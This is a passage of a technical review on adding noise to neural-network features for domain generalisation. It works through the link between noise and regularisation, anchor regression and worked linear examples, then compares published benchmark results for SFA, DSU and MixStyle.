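Let $z$ be a vector of fixed features and $y$ the number to predict, such as $+1$ for a horse and $-1$ for a dog. A predictor with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ leaves the residual $r=y-w^{\top}z-b$. Now add noise $\xi$ to the features, with mean zero and covariance $S$, independent of $z$ and $y$. The residual becomes $r-w^{\top}\xi$, and the average squared loss is

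$$\mathbb E\big[(r-w^{\top}\xi)^2\big]=\mathbb E[r^2]-2\,\mathbb E[r]\,w^{\top}\mathbb E[\xi]+\mathbb E\big[(w^{\top}\xi)^2\big]=\mathbb E[r^2]+w^{\top}Sw.$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. Training with noise therefore adds the penalty $w^{\top}Sw$ to the ordinary loss, and this penalty is large when the predictor relies on directions in which the noise is strong. For white noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is the ridge penalty $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived a penalty of this kind for small noise on the inputs of a neural network. For a linear predictor, the penalty is exact at any noise strength.

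Next, replace the noise with a real shift. In the target domain, the features are $z+v$ and the labels are unchanged. The shift $v$ may be constant or random, but it is independent of $z$ and $y$, and its second moment is at most $S$. In symbols, $\mathbb E[vv^{\top}]\preceq S$, which means that $\mathbb E[(u^{\top}v)^2]\le u^{\top}Su$ for every direction $u$. The loss on the target is

$$\mathbb E\big[(r-w^{\top}v)^2\big]=\mathbb E[r^2]-2\,\mathbb E[r]\,w^{\top}\mathbb E[v]+w^{\top}\mathbb E[vv^{\top}]w\;\le\;\mathbb E[r^2]+w^{\top}Sw.$$

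A shift can have a non-zero mean, so this time the middle term vanishes only if $\mathbb E[r]=0$, which fitting the intercept ensures. The constant shift $v=Sw/\sqrt{w^{\top}Sw}$, for example, reaches the bound, so the right-hand side is the largest loss over the permitted shifts. It also equals the average loss under noise.

### The matching result for anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, derive the same equality for measurement errors that are independent across features, and describe it as well known. Their own method takes the covariance from the data. It uses a recorded variable $A$, called the anchor, which can be a domain label, and it assumes a linear causal model in which $A$ shifts the other variables through a matrix $M$. The loss that the method minimises equals the worst loss over all shifts with

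$$vv^{\top}\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb E[AA^{\top}]\,M^{\top}.$$

The permitted shifts are in the directions in which the source domains differ, and $\gamma$ sets how large they can be relative to the differences already observed. At $\gamma=1$ the method is ordinary least squares, so ordinary least squares has a robustness guarantee too, as *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) also points out. In SFA-A, the class covariance serves as the right-hand side, but it mixes differences between domains with variation within them.

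Unlike the noise calculation, anchor regression allows a shift in a feature to change the label as well. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with one feature $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and the label $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$, where $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the domain, $H$ is a hidden common cause, and $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are standard Gaussian. In the target domain, $A$ is 1.8, which also shifts the label because $X$ causes $Y$. The mean squared error is 4.66 for least squares and 4.28 for anchor regression with $\gamma=5$. Adding noise to $X$ with variance $1.8^2=3.24$, just enough to cover the shift, raises the error to 6.00.

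Now suppose the domains stay as they were in training, but a miscalibrated sensor adds 1.8 to every reading of $X$ without affecting $Y$. The error is then 12.67 for least squares and 7.99 with the same noise. Feature noise models this second kind of shift. Changes of drawing style are closer to this kind, since a horse drawn in charcoal is still labelled a horse.

### Why the direction of the noise matters

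For a constant shift $v$, the condition $vv^{\top}\preceq I$ means that white noise with standard deviation 1 prepares a predictor only for shifts of length at most 1. In 512 dimensions, the noise itself has a typical length of $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$, but this length is spread over all 512 directions, while a change of style may put its whole length into one.

White noise needs a standard deviation of 22.6 in every dimension to cover a constant shift of length 22.6 in an arbitrary direction, and its typical length is then 512. If the direction $u$ is known, noise with covariance $512\,uu^{\top}$ covers the same shift with a typical length of only 22.6 and adds no noise in the other 511 directions. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, raise a similar objection to methods that protect against every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. In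 high dimensions, these methods protect against many shifts that will never occur, which makes their predictions too cautious. Shen and colleagues instead learn the directions from training domains with different means or variances.

A guarantee about squared loss is also not a guarantee about accuracy. Take two equally common classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$, feature means $m$ and $-m$, and the same covariance $\Sigma$ within each class. With plentiful data, the best weights under noise are

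$$w=(\Sigma+mm^{\top}+S)^{-1}m\;\propto\;(\Sigma+S)^{-1}m.$$

Accuracy depends only on the direction of $w$. If $S$ is a multiple of $\Sigma$, the direction stays the same, so class-shaped noise of any strength leaves the predictions unchanged. ISDA's gains on CIFAR-100 must come from something this setting leaves out, such as limited data, the cross-entropy loss, differences between the class covariances or changes in the features.

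White noise does change the predictor's direction, though not always for the better. In the earlier example of painted and photographed horses, the class covariance was $\operatorname{diag}(4.25,\,0.25)$, with the large variance along the axis that separates the styles. Suppose that dogs have the same covariance and that the two classes differ equally along both axes. Without noise, the predictor gives the stable vertical feature 17 times the weight of the style-dependent one. White noise with a total variance of 4.5 lowers this ratio to 2.6, so the predictor relies more on style. Noise of the same total variance along the style axis alone raises the ratio to 35.

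### New variation and misleading correlation

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization*, use a standard example in which a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand fails on a cow standing on sand because it has learned to recognise the background. They distinguish diversity shift, where the target domain contains new kinds of variation, from correlation shift, where a feature that used to go with one class no longer does.

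The formula for $w$ gives numbers for both cases. Suppose one feature describes the animal's shape and another describes how green the background is. Both features average $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels. Within each class, shape has a variance of 1, because many animals are blurred or half hidden, while greenness has a variance of 0.25. In the first target domain, a drought lowers greenness by 2 in every picture. In the second, the cows stand on sand and the camels on grass, so greenness falls by 2 for cows and rises by 2 for camels. Each picture moves the same distance in both domains. The table gives the accuracy (%).

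| Training noise | Source | Drought | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 54.5 | 9.0 |
| Class-shaped, any strength | 98.7 | 54.5 | 9.0 |
| White, variance 1 | 97.9 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| White, variance 10 | 96.6 | 73.7 | 47.4 |
| Greenness only, variance 4 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 77.6 |

White noise helps in the drought. It also helps when the backgrounds are swapped, but accuracy there stays below 50% however strong the noise is, because the predictor always gives greenness more weight than shape. Even this partial improvement depends on greenness varying less than shape within each class; if it varied more, white noise would increase its share of the weight. Class-shaped noise has no effect because it leaves the direction of $w$ unchanged.

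The swapped backgrounds also break the assumption that the shift is independent of the label, so the cross term $-2\,\mathbb E[r\,w^{\top}v]$ in the target loss is no longer zero. Without noise, the squared loss rises by 1.78 in the drought and by 2.22 after the swap, and the difference of 0.44 is this cross term. Noise drawn independently of the label does not reproduce this term.

The last row of the table shows that noise can weaken a misleading correlation if someone knows which directions to add it to. In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for a linear Gaussian model in which a hidden cause affects both the features and the outcome. They restrict the noise to directions that don't influence the true outcome. Noise restricted this way never makes the estimated effect of the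 features worse, and it improves the estimate exactly when some of it falls on spurious features. The result doesn't cover white noise, which also disturbs the features that affect the outcome.

Akbar and colleagues tested the idea on a small optical device in which a light sensor measures a 3-by-3-pixel image while a hidden variable disturbs both the camera and the sensor. Adding Gaussian noise with one tenth of the pixels' covariance brought the fitted predictor closer to the true one. For a predictor that is linear in the pixels, this noise would only divide all the weights by 1.1. Most of the fitted predictors were quadratic, so the noise could do more than shrink the weights, but shrinkage may still explain part of the gain.

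A more common remedy for misleading correlations is to add a penalty that makes one classifier work equally well in every source domain, which requires domain labels. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that such penalties beat ERM under correlation shift but do poorly under diversity shift, so they combine a penalty with random, label-preserving movements of the features. With a ResNet-18, the combination averaged 67.1% accuracy over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, compared with 64.6% for the penalty alone and 63.8% for ERM. This result fits the idea that noise and invariance penalties address different shifts, although a trained module generates the movements here, whereas noise is usually drawn from a fixed distribution.

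### From linear predictors to deep networks

In a deep network, the loss is a curved function of the features, so the penalty is only an approximation for small noise. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived it for white noise in the hidden layers. The same expansion for noise of covariance $S$ in a single layer gives

$$\mathbb E_{\xi}[\ell(z+\xi)]\approx\ell(z)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big(S\,J^{\top}HJ\big).$$

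The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the features, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The penalty therefore discourages sensitivity to feature changes in the directions of the noise. For two classes, with score $s$ and predicted probability $p$, the penalty is $\frac12p(1-p)\,\nabla s^{\top}S\,\nabla s$, so it is largest for images where $p$ is near $\frac12$.

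The expansion is accurate only for small noise, as the digit from the worked pass of SFA-S shows. Its score was $s=z_1-z_2-z_3=0.5$. With white offsets of variance 1 and no multiplier, the expansion predicts an added loss of 0.353, while numerical integration gives 0.285. At variance 10, the prediction is 3.53 and the true value is 1.59. Cross-entropy grows roughly in proportion to how wrong the score is, so under strong noise the average loss grows with the standard deviation rather than the variance. The expansion is therefore unreliable for the strong half of the SFA-S strength ablation.

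Approximating the noise by a penalty works better when the noise is moderate. Camuto and colleagues found that the penalty was larger than the neglected terms in six-layer networks with noise variances from 0.1 to 4, at least at the start of training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, training with the penalty instead of the noise gave almost the same test loss at variance 0.1. These experiments support the approximation, but they don't show whether the penalty helps on unseen domains, because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

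The worst-case interpretation carries over less well. A small constant shift $v$ changes the average loss by

$$\mathbb E[g]^{\top}v+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}\mathbb E\big[J^{\top}HJ\big]v$$

plus smaller terms, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. (This leaves out the curvature of the network itself, which is zero for ReLU networks almost everywhere.) Just before the final linear layer, the average gradient is zero once training has fitted the biases, for the same reason that $\mathbb E[r]=0$ in the linear case. Earlier in the network, the outputs respond differently to the features of different images, and the average gradient need not vanish. A constant shift can then raise the loss in proportion to its length, an effect that noise with mean zero averages away.

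This analysis assumes fixed features. In practice, the extractor $F$ trains along with the classifier, so the real shift between two versions of an image, $F(x')-F(x)$, changes during training. Suppose a shift has length 3 and white noise covers length 1. If the network doubles its features to reduce the relative effect of the noise, the shift has length 6 and the noise still covers 1. Class-shaped noise avoids this problem because it grows with the features. But with either kind of noise, the extractor could learn features that respond more strongly to a new style, because the training loss doesn't use target images. The theorem describes the best classifier for given features, but SFA-S and DSU may largely change the features themselves.

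### What has to hold, and cases where it fails

1. The perturbation must be label-preserving. A stroke that closes the open side of a 3 turns it into an 8, and a change in tissue features that amounts to a tumour is not a change of scanner. The penalty $w^{\top}Sw$ is the same whether or not the noise carries examples across the class boundary, so the algebra gives no warning.

2. Real shifts must lie in directions that the noise covers. A constant shift is covered only if $v^{\top}S^{-1}v\le1$. With the horses' covariance of $\operatorname{diag}(4.25,\,0.25)$, that includes a shift of 2 along the style axis but not one of 0.6 along the other.

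3. The size must be right. Noise that is too weak leaves the shift uncovered, and noise that is too strong sacrifices accuracy to guard against shifts that never come. In the anchor regression example, the true causal coefficient protects against arbitrarily large shifts of $X$, yet at a shift of 1.8 its error is 5.00, worse than that of least squares. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) suggests choosing $\gamma$ by leaving out one training environment at a time, which is impossible without domain labels.

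4. The shift must move the features without changing how they relate to the label. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, study the opposite case, in which the correct prediction rule itself depends on the domain. An indistinct shape at a forest camera, for instance, may be most likely to belong to a different species from the same shape on a savanna. In a linear model of this situation, they prove that any single predictor trained on the pooled domains has avoidable error, even if its inputs include the style. Noise only changes which single predictor training selects.

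5. The target features must stay near the source features. A linear predictor has the same slope everywhere, but the penalty for a deep network measures slopes only at the training examples. The network can be insensitive around every photograph and still change its prediction abruptly somewhere between the photographs and the sketches.

### Generic and targeted augmentation

The example of the cows treats the whole background as misleading. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, argue that some features that vary between domains are worth keeping. They sort the contents of a wildlife photograph into four groups, according to whether they help to identify the species in all domains and whether they vary between cameras:

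| | Varies between cameras | Does not vary between cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to identify the species | Habitat (savanna or forest) | The animal itself |
| Does not help | Details such as the number of trees | The direction the animal faces |

A generic augmentation, such as a horizontal flip, randomises only the bottom right cell. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises the whole left column, and a targeted one randomises only the bottom left cell.

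Gao and colleagues compare the three kinds of augmentation in a linear regression model with unlimited data from each of $D$ training domains. The domain-dependent features have $p$ dimensions, of which only a few are useful. Let $C$ be the extra error, compared with the best possible linear predictor, from ignoring all domain-dependent features. Domain-invariant augmentation has an extra error of exactly $C$, however many domains there are. With generic augmentation or none, the expected extra error is at least $C(1-D/p)$ when $D<p$. With targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly as $(\log D)/D$ once there are enough domains. Their simulations use 5 useful dimensions, 500 spurious ones and ten times as much variance between domains as within them. In these settings, the expected extra error with 200 training domains is at least $0.60\,C$ without augmentation and at most about $0.06\,C$ with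 targeted augmentation.

Additive noise is not one of their three types, but their proof extends to it. Let $M$ be the average of $\mu_d\mu_d^{\top}$ over the training domains, where $\mu_d$ is the mean of the domain-dependent features in domain $d$. If $\beta$ holds the true weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within domains, training with noise of covariance $S$ gives the weights

$$(\sigma^2I+M+S)^{-1}M\beta.$$

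The matrix $M$ spans at most $D$ directions. When $S$ is white, or a multiple of the features' overall second moment $\sigma^2I+M$, the weights in the remaining $p-D$ directions are zero, just as they are without noise. The loss from those directions gives the bound $C(1-D/p)$, which therefore holds for both kinds of noise at any strength. Noise can do better only if it treats habitat and tree count differently, but the source data cannot fully separate the two when there are fewer domains than dimensions.

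Gao and colleagues made this distinction by hand in experiments with deep networks. On iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset, they pasted each animal onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species. This gave a macro F1 score, which weights every species equally, of 36.5 on unseen cameras, compared with 34.7 for pasting onto any background and 30.2 without augmentation. On birdsong recordings, using backgrounds only from the same region gave 37.8, compared with 33.7 for all regions. On Camelyon17, randomly changing the stain colour gave 90.5% on unseen hospitals, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods.

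These results support the advice to choose directions deliberately, but all the augmentations altered images or sound recordings, and someone had to know what to alter. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice by perturbing an image most at the spatial frequencies to which the loss is most sensitive, but it also mixes in unlabelled target images, so it performs domain adaptation. Generic augmentation also did better in practice than in the theorem, as expected with limited data. In simulations with 5,000 examples instead of 100,000, it reduced the error on new domains because it kept the predictor from memorising individual examples. Feature noise may help for the same reason, even if it doesn't resemble any domain.

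### Bounds for nonlinear models

Several recent theorems do not assume linearity, but their conclusions are much less specific. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) assumes that the augmentation can produce every point within some distance of each training image, and that the network reaches zero loss on the augmented images. It concludes that training ends in a flatter minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and derives a bound on the target error.

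Gaussian noise of any strength and almost any shape can produce every point, so the first assumption can't be used to distinguish good noise from bad. The bound also includes the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and target distributions assign to the same event. Augmentation doesn't reduce this term. For photographs and sketches, which are almost always easy to tell apart, the term is close to 1, so the bound puts almost no limit on the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

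*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) gives a bound that uses a different divergence, the one between the original and the augmented data. That term disappears if the test data follow the augmented distribution. The bound formalizes the idea that noise works when it matches the shift, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether the noise matches.

Zhu and colleagues count randomly moved copies of features as additional examples, and so prove a tighter error bound for linear predictors trained on them. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, object that copies of one image are not independent of one another. In their own analysis, augmentation loosens the bounds, and they need stricter conditions to determine whether it helps or harms domain generalisation than to determine this for ordinary test data. Neither result settles whether augmentation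 reduces the actual error, because an upper bound can tighten or loosen without the error changing.

The table lists what the main results assume and the data on which their proposers tested the corresponding methods.

| Result | Main assumptions | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Camuto and colleagues | Smooth network, small white noise | Noise in deep features, no domain shift |
| Shen and colleagues | Linear causal model, squared loss, a reference domain with the weakest disturbances | Single-cell and intensive-care data |
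| Gao and colleagues | Linear regression, unlimited data per domain | Deep networks, altered images and sound |
| Akbar and colleagues | Linear Gaussian model, noise that cannot affect the outcome | Simulations, optical device, coloured digits |
| Yoo and Yoon | Augmentation covers a region around each image, zero training loss | Deep networks, altered images |
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear predictor, moved copies count as new examples | Learned movements of deep features, unseen domains |

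Only Zhu and colleagues perturbed deep features and tested on unseen domains, and their theorem does not describe the shift to the target. Measuring real shifts on a benchmark with target labels would test the worst-case result more directly. For each class, one could compute the difference $\delta$ between its average features in the held-out domain and in the source domains, and then $\delta^{\top}S^{-1}\delta$ for the noise used in training. A value above 1 would mean that the noise doesn't cover even the average shift of that class.

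## Results on image classification benchmarks

Accuracy on held-out domains is a less direct test than measuring the shifts themselves, but researchers have published far more accuracy results. The SFA and DSU papers report average gains over ERM of 0.8 to 5.9 points. Researchers proposing competing methods have since tested DSU on other networks, with results on individual benchmarks ranging from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.3.

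### The proposers' own results

Li and colleagues tested SFA on three benchmarks. The table gives average leave-one-domain-out accuracy (%).

| Benchmark | Network | Starting weights | ERM | SFA-S | SFA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | 4 convolutional layers | Random | 73.7 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 79.1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| VLCS | AlexNet | ImageNet | 72.7 | 73.5 | 74.0 |

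The gain is by far the largest on Digits-DG, the only one of the three benchmarks where the network started from random weights. Li and colleagues also left out the usual image augmentation there. Both choices probably left more room for improvement, so the larger gain is not evidence that noise works better on digits than on drawings.

On Digits-DG, SFA-S improved accuracy over ERM by 0.9 points on MNIST and by 6.5 to 7.5 points on each of the other three targets. The share of errors it removed was more similar across targets, at 21% on MNIST, 18% on MNIST-M, 19% on SVHN and 30% on SYN. MNIST contributes little to the average gain mainly because ERM already classifies 95.8% of it correctly.

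On PACS, the gains come from the art painting, cartoon and sketch domains. The next table includes the DSU results of Li, Dai and colleagues, who also used a ResNet-18 but had a different ERM baseline.

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (baseline for SFA) | 77.6 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| SFA-S | 80.1 | 76.2 | 94.1 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| SFA-A | 81.2 | 77.8 | 93.9 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
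| ERM (baseline for DSU) | 74.3 | 76.7 | 96.4 | 68.7 | 79.0 |
| MixStyle | 82.3 | 79.0 | 96.3 | 73.8 | 82.8 |
| DSU | 83.6 | 79.6 | 95.8 | 77.6 | 84.1 |

DSU gained 9.3 points on art and 8.9 on sketches, together almost nine-tenths of its total gain. It lost 0.6 points on photos, where both forms of SFA also lost a little. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that the baseline does better on photos because it keeps more of what the network learned about them from ImageNet.

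The two ERM baselines have nearly the same average, but they differ by 3.3 points on art and 2.8 on cartoons. Measured against the SFA baseline, DSU would gain 6.0 points on art and 5.7 on cartoons, and it would gain 1.4 on photos instead of losing 0.6. The average gain is therefore more reliable than the gains on individual targets.

On VLCS, SFA-A gained 3.6 points on SUN, 2.8 on LabelMe and 0.3 on Caltech, but lost 1.5 on PASCAL VOC. ERM scored 71.9% on PASCAL VOC, the highest of the thirteen methods in the table. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that SFA-S, which scored 69.6%, stands out on that target.

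They also added SFA-A to two existing methods, which they reran from the published code. SFA-A raised the average PACS accuracy of EISNet, which uses auxiliary training tasks, from 81.9% to 82.5%, and that of DDAIG, which generates altered images, from 81.0% to 81.8%. These gains are much smaller than the 2.6-point gain over ERM. The noise and the other methods may correct some of the same errors, but chance is also hard to rule out without error bars.

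### Seven benchmarks in the XDomainMix paper

Liu, Zou and colleagues compared ERM, MixStyle and DSU with XDomainMix, their own feature-mixing method. They used a DenseNet-121 for Camelyon17 and FMoW and a pretrained ResNet-50 for the other datasets. The table gives accuracy (%), measured in the worst region for FMoW. Liu, Zou and colleagues produced the results marked with an asterisk themselves and copied the others from earlier papers.

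| Benchmark | ERM | MixStyle | DSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 85.5 ± 0.6* |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 77.2 ± 0.5* |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 60.4 ± 0.3 | 65.7 ± 0.4* |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 41.5 ± 0.9* |
| DomainNet | 43.8 ± 0.1 | 34.0 ± 0.1 | 42.6 ± 0.2* |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 62.6 ± 6.3* | 69.6 ± 6.3* |
| FMoW | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 32.9 ± 0.5* | 32.5 ± 0.6* |
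| Average | 60.3 | 56.7 | 59.2 |

DSU's earlier five-point gain on PACS does not appear in these results. DSU averages 1.1 points below ERM, and more than half of that deficit comes from TerraIncognita. MixStyle averages 3.6 points below ERM, mostly because of its results on DomainNet, Camelyon17 and OfficeHome.

The Camelyon17 results vary widely from run to run. If the errors are standard deviations over ten runs for each method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.8 points. DSU's deficit of 0.7 points is then negligible, but MixStyle's deficit of 7.7 points is probably real because it is about 2.7 standard errors.

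Liu, Zou and colleagues ran DSU on all seven benchmarks, MixStyle on only two, and ERM on none, so most of the table compares scores from different pipelines.

### Copied baselines

The copied MixStyle results seem to come from *SWAD* (2021), which introduced a method of averaging a network's weights over many training steps. *SWAD* reports the same MixStyle score on OfficeHome, 60.4%, and two scores for ERM, 66.5% from DomainBed and 67.6%. The second ERM score has the same mark as the MixStyle score, so both are evidently from new runs. Compared with the new ERM run, MixStyle gained 1.3 points on clipart but lost 12.0 on art, 9.0 on product pictures and 8.9 on real photos. If MixStyle had only failed to imitate the shift, accuracy would have stayed about the same, so in these runs it must have damaged features that the network needed.

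*LatentDR* (Liu, Khose and colleagues, 2023) used the MixStyle scores from the table above but reran ERM, which reached 84.1% on PACS and 76.7% on VLCS. Against these ERM scores, MixStyle appears to gain 1.1 points on PACS and 1.2 on VLCS, whereas in the table it loses 0.3 points on PACS and gains 0.4 on VLCS. Across the five DomainBed datasets, MixStyle averages 60.3% in this comparison and ERM 62.9%.

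ERM's reported accuracy on DomainNet varies considerably. With a ResNet-50, its average is 40.9% in the original DomainBed results, 41.9% in the runs of Liu, Khose and colleagues, 43.8% in the table above and 48.5% in *High-Rate Mixout* (2025). Liu, Zou and colleagues used the DomainBed scores for most of the other benchmarks. If they had also used them for DomainNet, DSU's 42.6% would have been a gain of 1.7 points over ERM instead of a loss of 1.2.

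MixStyle's low score on DomainNet is also uncertain. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 40.9% instead of 34.0%, which would match DomainBed's ERM.

### Comparisons within one pipeline

A fair comparison between ERM and a noise method requires running both through the same pipeline. Zhu and colleagues report such a comparison for MixStyle with a ResNet-18, in which MixStyle averages 64.6% over four benchmarks and ERM averages 63.8%. They took both results from a single earlier study that ran all its methods on the DomainBed platform.

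*SETA* (2024) compares MixStyle and DSU with ERM on two newer networks pretrained on ImageNet: Swin-T, a transformer with 27 million parameters, and GFNet-H-Ti, which has 14 million parameters and mixes information between image patches without attention. Each result is an average over three runs. The table gives the difference from ERM in percentage points and includes the ResNet-50 results of Liu, Zou and colleagues for comparison.

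| Method | Network | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixStyle | ResNet-18 | +2.8 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +2.1 | – |
| MixStyle | ResNet-50 (both copied) | −0.3 | +0.4 | −6.1 | −2.1 | −9.8 |
| MixStyle | Swin-T | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −4.5 |
| MixStyle | GFNet-H-Ti | +1.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| DSU | ResNet-50 (ERM copied) | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −4.6 | −1.2 |
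| DSU | Swin-T | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| DSU | GFNet-H-Ti | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

DSU scores higher than ERM in all ten comparisons on Swin-T and GFNet-H-Ti, by an average of 0.4 points on Swin-T and 0.7 on GFNet-H-Ti, but most of the individual differences are within the error bars. The Swin-T comparison is more reliable, because three of the five ERM scores for GFNet-H-Ti appear to have only one decimal place, with a zero added, and may come from an earlier paper.

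MixStyle's gain on PACS with a ResNet-18 does hold up. Its proposers measured 3.3 points, and the DomainBed runs give 2.8.

Adding noise to channel statistics also helps a little as part of a larger method. In an ablation from *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), average accuracy over four target domains rose from 81.0% without augmentation to 81.9% with MixStyle and 81.7% with DSU, with errors of 0.3 to 0.6 points. In the same paper, an image's domain could still be identified from its altered statistics, so neither method had hidden the original style.

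Whether DSU is better than MixStyle depends on the benchmark and the network. DSU was 1.3 points ahead on PACS with a ResNet-18. With a ResNet-50, *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023) reports 86.3% for MixStyle and 86.1% for DSU. The clearest difference is on DomainNet, where MixStyle lost several points on both newer networks and DSU lost none.

### Gaussian noise outside the SFA paper

No other group seems to have published a rerun of SFA. Zhu et al.; Liu, Zou et al.; and Liu, Khose et al. all cite it, but none includes it in a results table. The gains of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.8 points for SFA-S therefore rest on one group's experiments, reported without error bars.

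An ablation of *LatentDR* comes closest to a rerun. The full method first degrades an image's final features using other images in the batch, then trains a second module to restore the class information. Liu, Khose and colleagues replaced the first step with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and left out the second. The table gives accuracy (%) on PACS with a ResNet-50.

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
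|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 80.6 | 95.9 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 85.0 | 78.1 | 96.5 | 75.6 | 83.8 |
| Gaussian noise and restoration | 87.4 | 79.7 | 97.1 | 77.1 | 85.3 |

Gaussian noise alone lowered overall accuracy, but only because of cartoons. Accuracy on the other three targets rose by 0.1 to 0.6 points. This version differs from SFA-S in that it has no random multiplier, which was the most useful single component on Digits-DG. The labels may also differ. In the full method, the network learns to assign degraded features the average label of the batch instead of their original class. If the Gaussian version did this too, it trained the network to make uncertain predictions for noisy features, whereas SFA-S trains it to classify them correctly.

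Dropout is another kind of feature noise. In *High-Rate Mixout*, high-rate dropout scored 47.4% on DomainNet with a ResNet-50, 1.1 points below ERM. The errors on the two scores are 0.2 and 0.5 points, so the difference is probably real. ERM was unusually strong in that experiment, which left less room for any regulariser to improve on it.

### Why the studies disagree

Network size seems to matter on PACS. DSU gained 5.1 points with a ResNet-18, which has about 12 million parameters, and 2.3 with GFNet-H-Ti, which has 14 million. With the two larger networks, ResNet-50 and Swin-T, it gained 0.0 and 0.7. Small networks may overfit to style more easily, or larger ones may learn robust features from ImageNet without help. Four networks with different architectures and training recipes are not enough to tell. A ResNet-50 with ERM scores 84% to 85.5% on PACS, about the same as a ResNet-18 with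 DSU, so a practitioner using a ResNet-18 could gain about as much by switching to the larger network as by adding DSU.

Tuning was uneven. Liu, Zou and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for DSU on the DomainBed datasets, but kept its recommended activation probability of 0.5. On Camelyon17 and FMoW, they tried three learning rates. The *SETA* experiments used DomainBed's default training settings throughout and tuned only the two settings specific to SETA, with 28 possible combinations. This gives SETA an advantage over DSU but cannot explain why DSU did slightly better than ERM.

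Li, Dai and colleagues chose the layers for DSU by accuracy on the target domain. This can explain only part of DSU's original gain, since even the worst of their three sets of positions was 3.2 points above ERM.

The rule for model selection also differs. Liu, Zou and colleagues used pooled validation data from the training domains for the DomainBed datasets, as did the *SETA* experiments. Zhu and colleagues' table reports results from holding out one training domain at a time, which is more favorable to strong noise. Scores obtained under different rules are not comparable. For example, *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) reprints a DomainBed table for another selection rule, in which ERM scores 83.0% on PACS. Comparing MixStyle's 85.2% with that figure would produce a spurious gain of 2.2 points.

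Chance explains some of the smaller disagreements, but not DSU's deficit of 4.6 points on TerraIncognita. The deficit is 2.3 times the standard error of the difference if the reported errors are standard errors of the averages, and about four times the standard error if they are standard deviations over three runs.

When a network is pretrained on ImageNet, adding noise to its features helps less on target domains that resemble ImageNet, as the results on PACS photos show. Noise does not always help networks trained from random weights, however. The networks for Camelyon17 and Digits-DG were both trained this way, but neither MixStyle nor DSU improved on ERM on Camelyon17.

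If the kind of shift explains the results, noise on channel statistics should help when the drawing style changes and fail when the place or the instrument changes. The results on PACS and Camelyon17 fit this pattern, but those on TerraIncognita, where the camera's location changes, fit it only with a ResNet-50. MixStyle gained 2.1 points there with a ResNet-18, and DSU gained slightly on both newer networks. The large loss on TerraIncognita may therefore have more to do with the ResNet-50 runs than with the benchmark.

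A measurement by Liu, Zou and colleagues might have explained this result. They compared the covariance matrices of each class's features across training domains. On TerraIncognita, the average squared distance between these matrices was 0.50 for ERM and 9.18 for DSU, which could mean that DSU made the domains less alike. But doubling the size of the features would alone multiply this distance by 16. RSC, which discards the most active features, had a distance of 29.9 and still scored 46.6%, slightly more than ERM.

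MixStyle did worst on DomainNet and OfficeHome, which fits the expectation even less well because their domains differ mostly in style. These datasets also have the most classes, 345 and 65, while PACS has seven. A classifier hardly needs colour or texture to tell a horse from a guitar, but with hundreds of classes, some pairs may differ mainly in such properties, which channel statistics capture. Swapping the statistics of two images would then remove evidence about the class. DSU's independent draws rarely have this effect, which could be why it avoids the loss in accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, for example by training on DomainNet with fewer classes.

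### How many methods beat ERM

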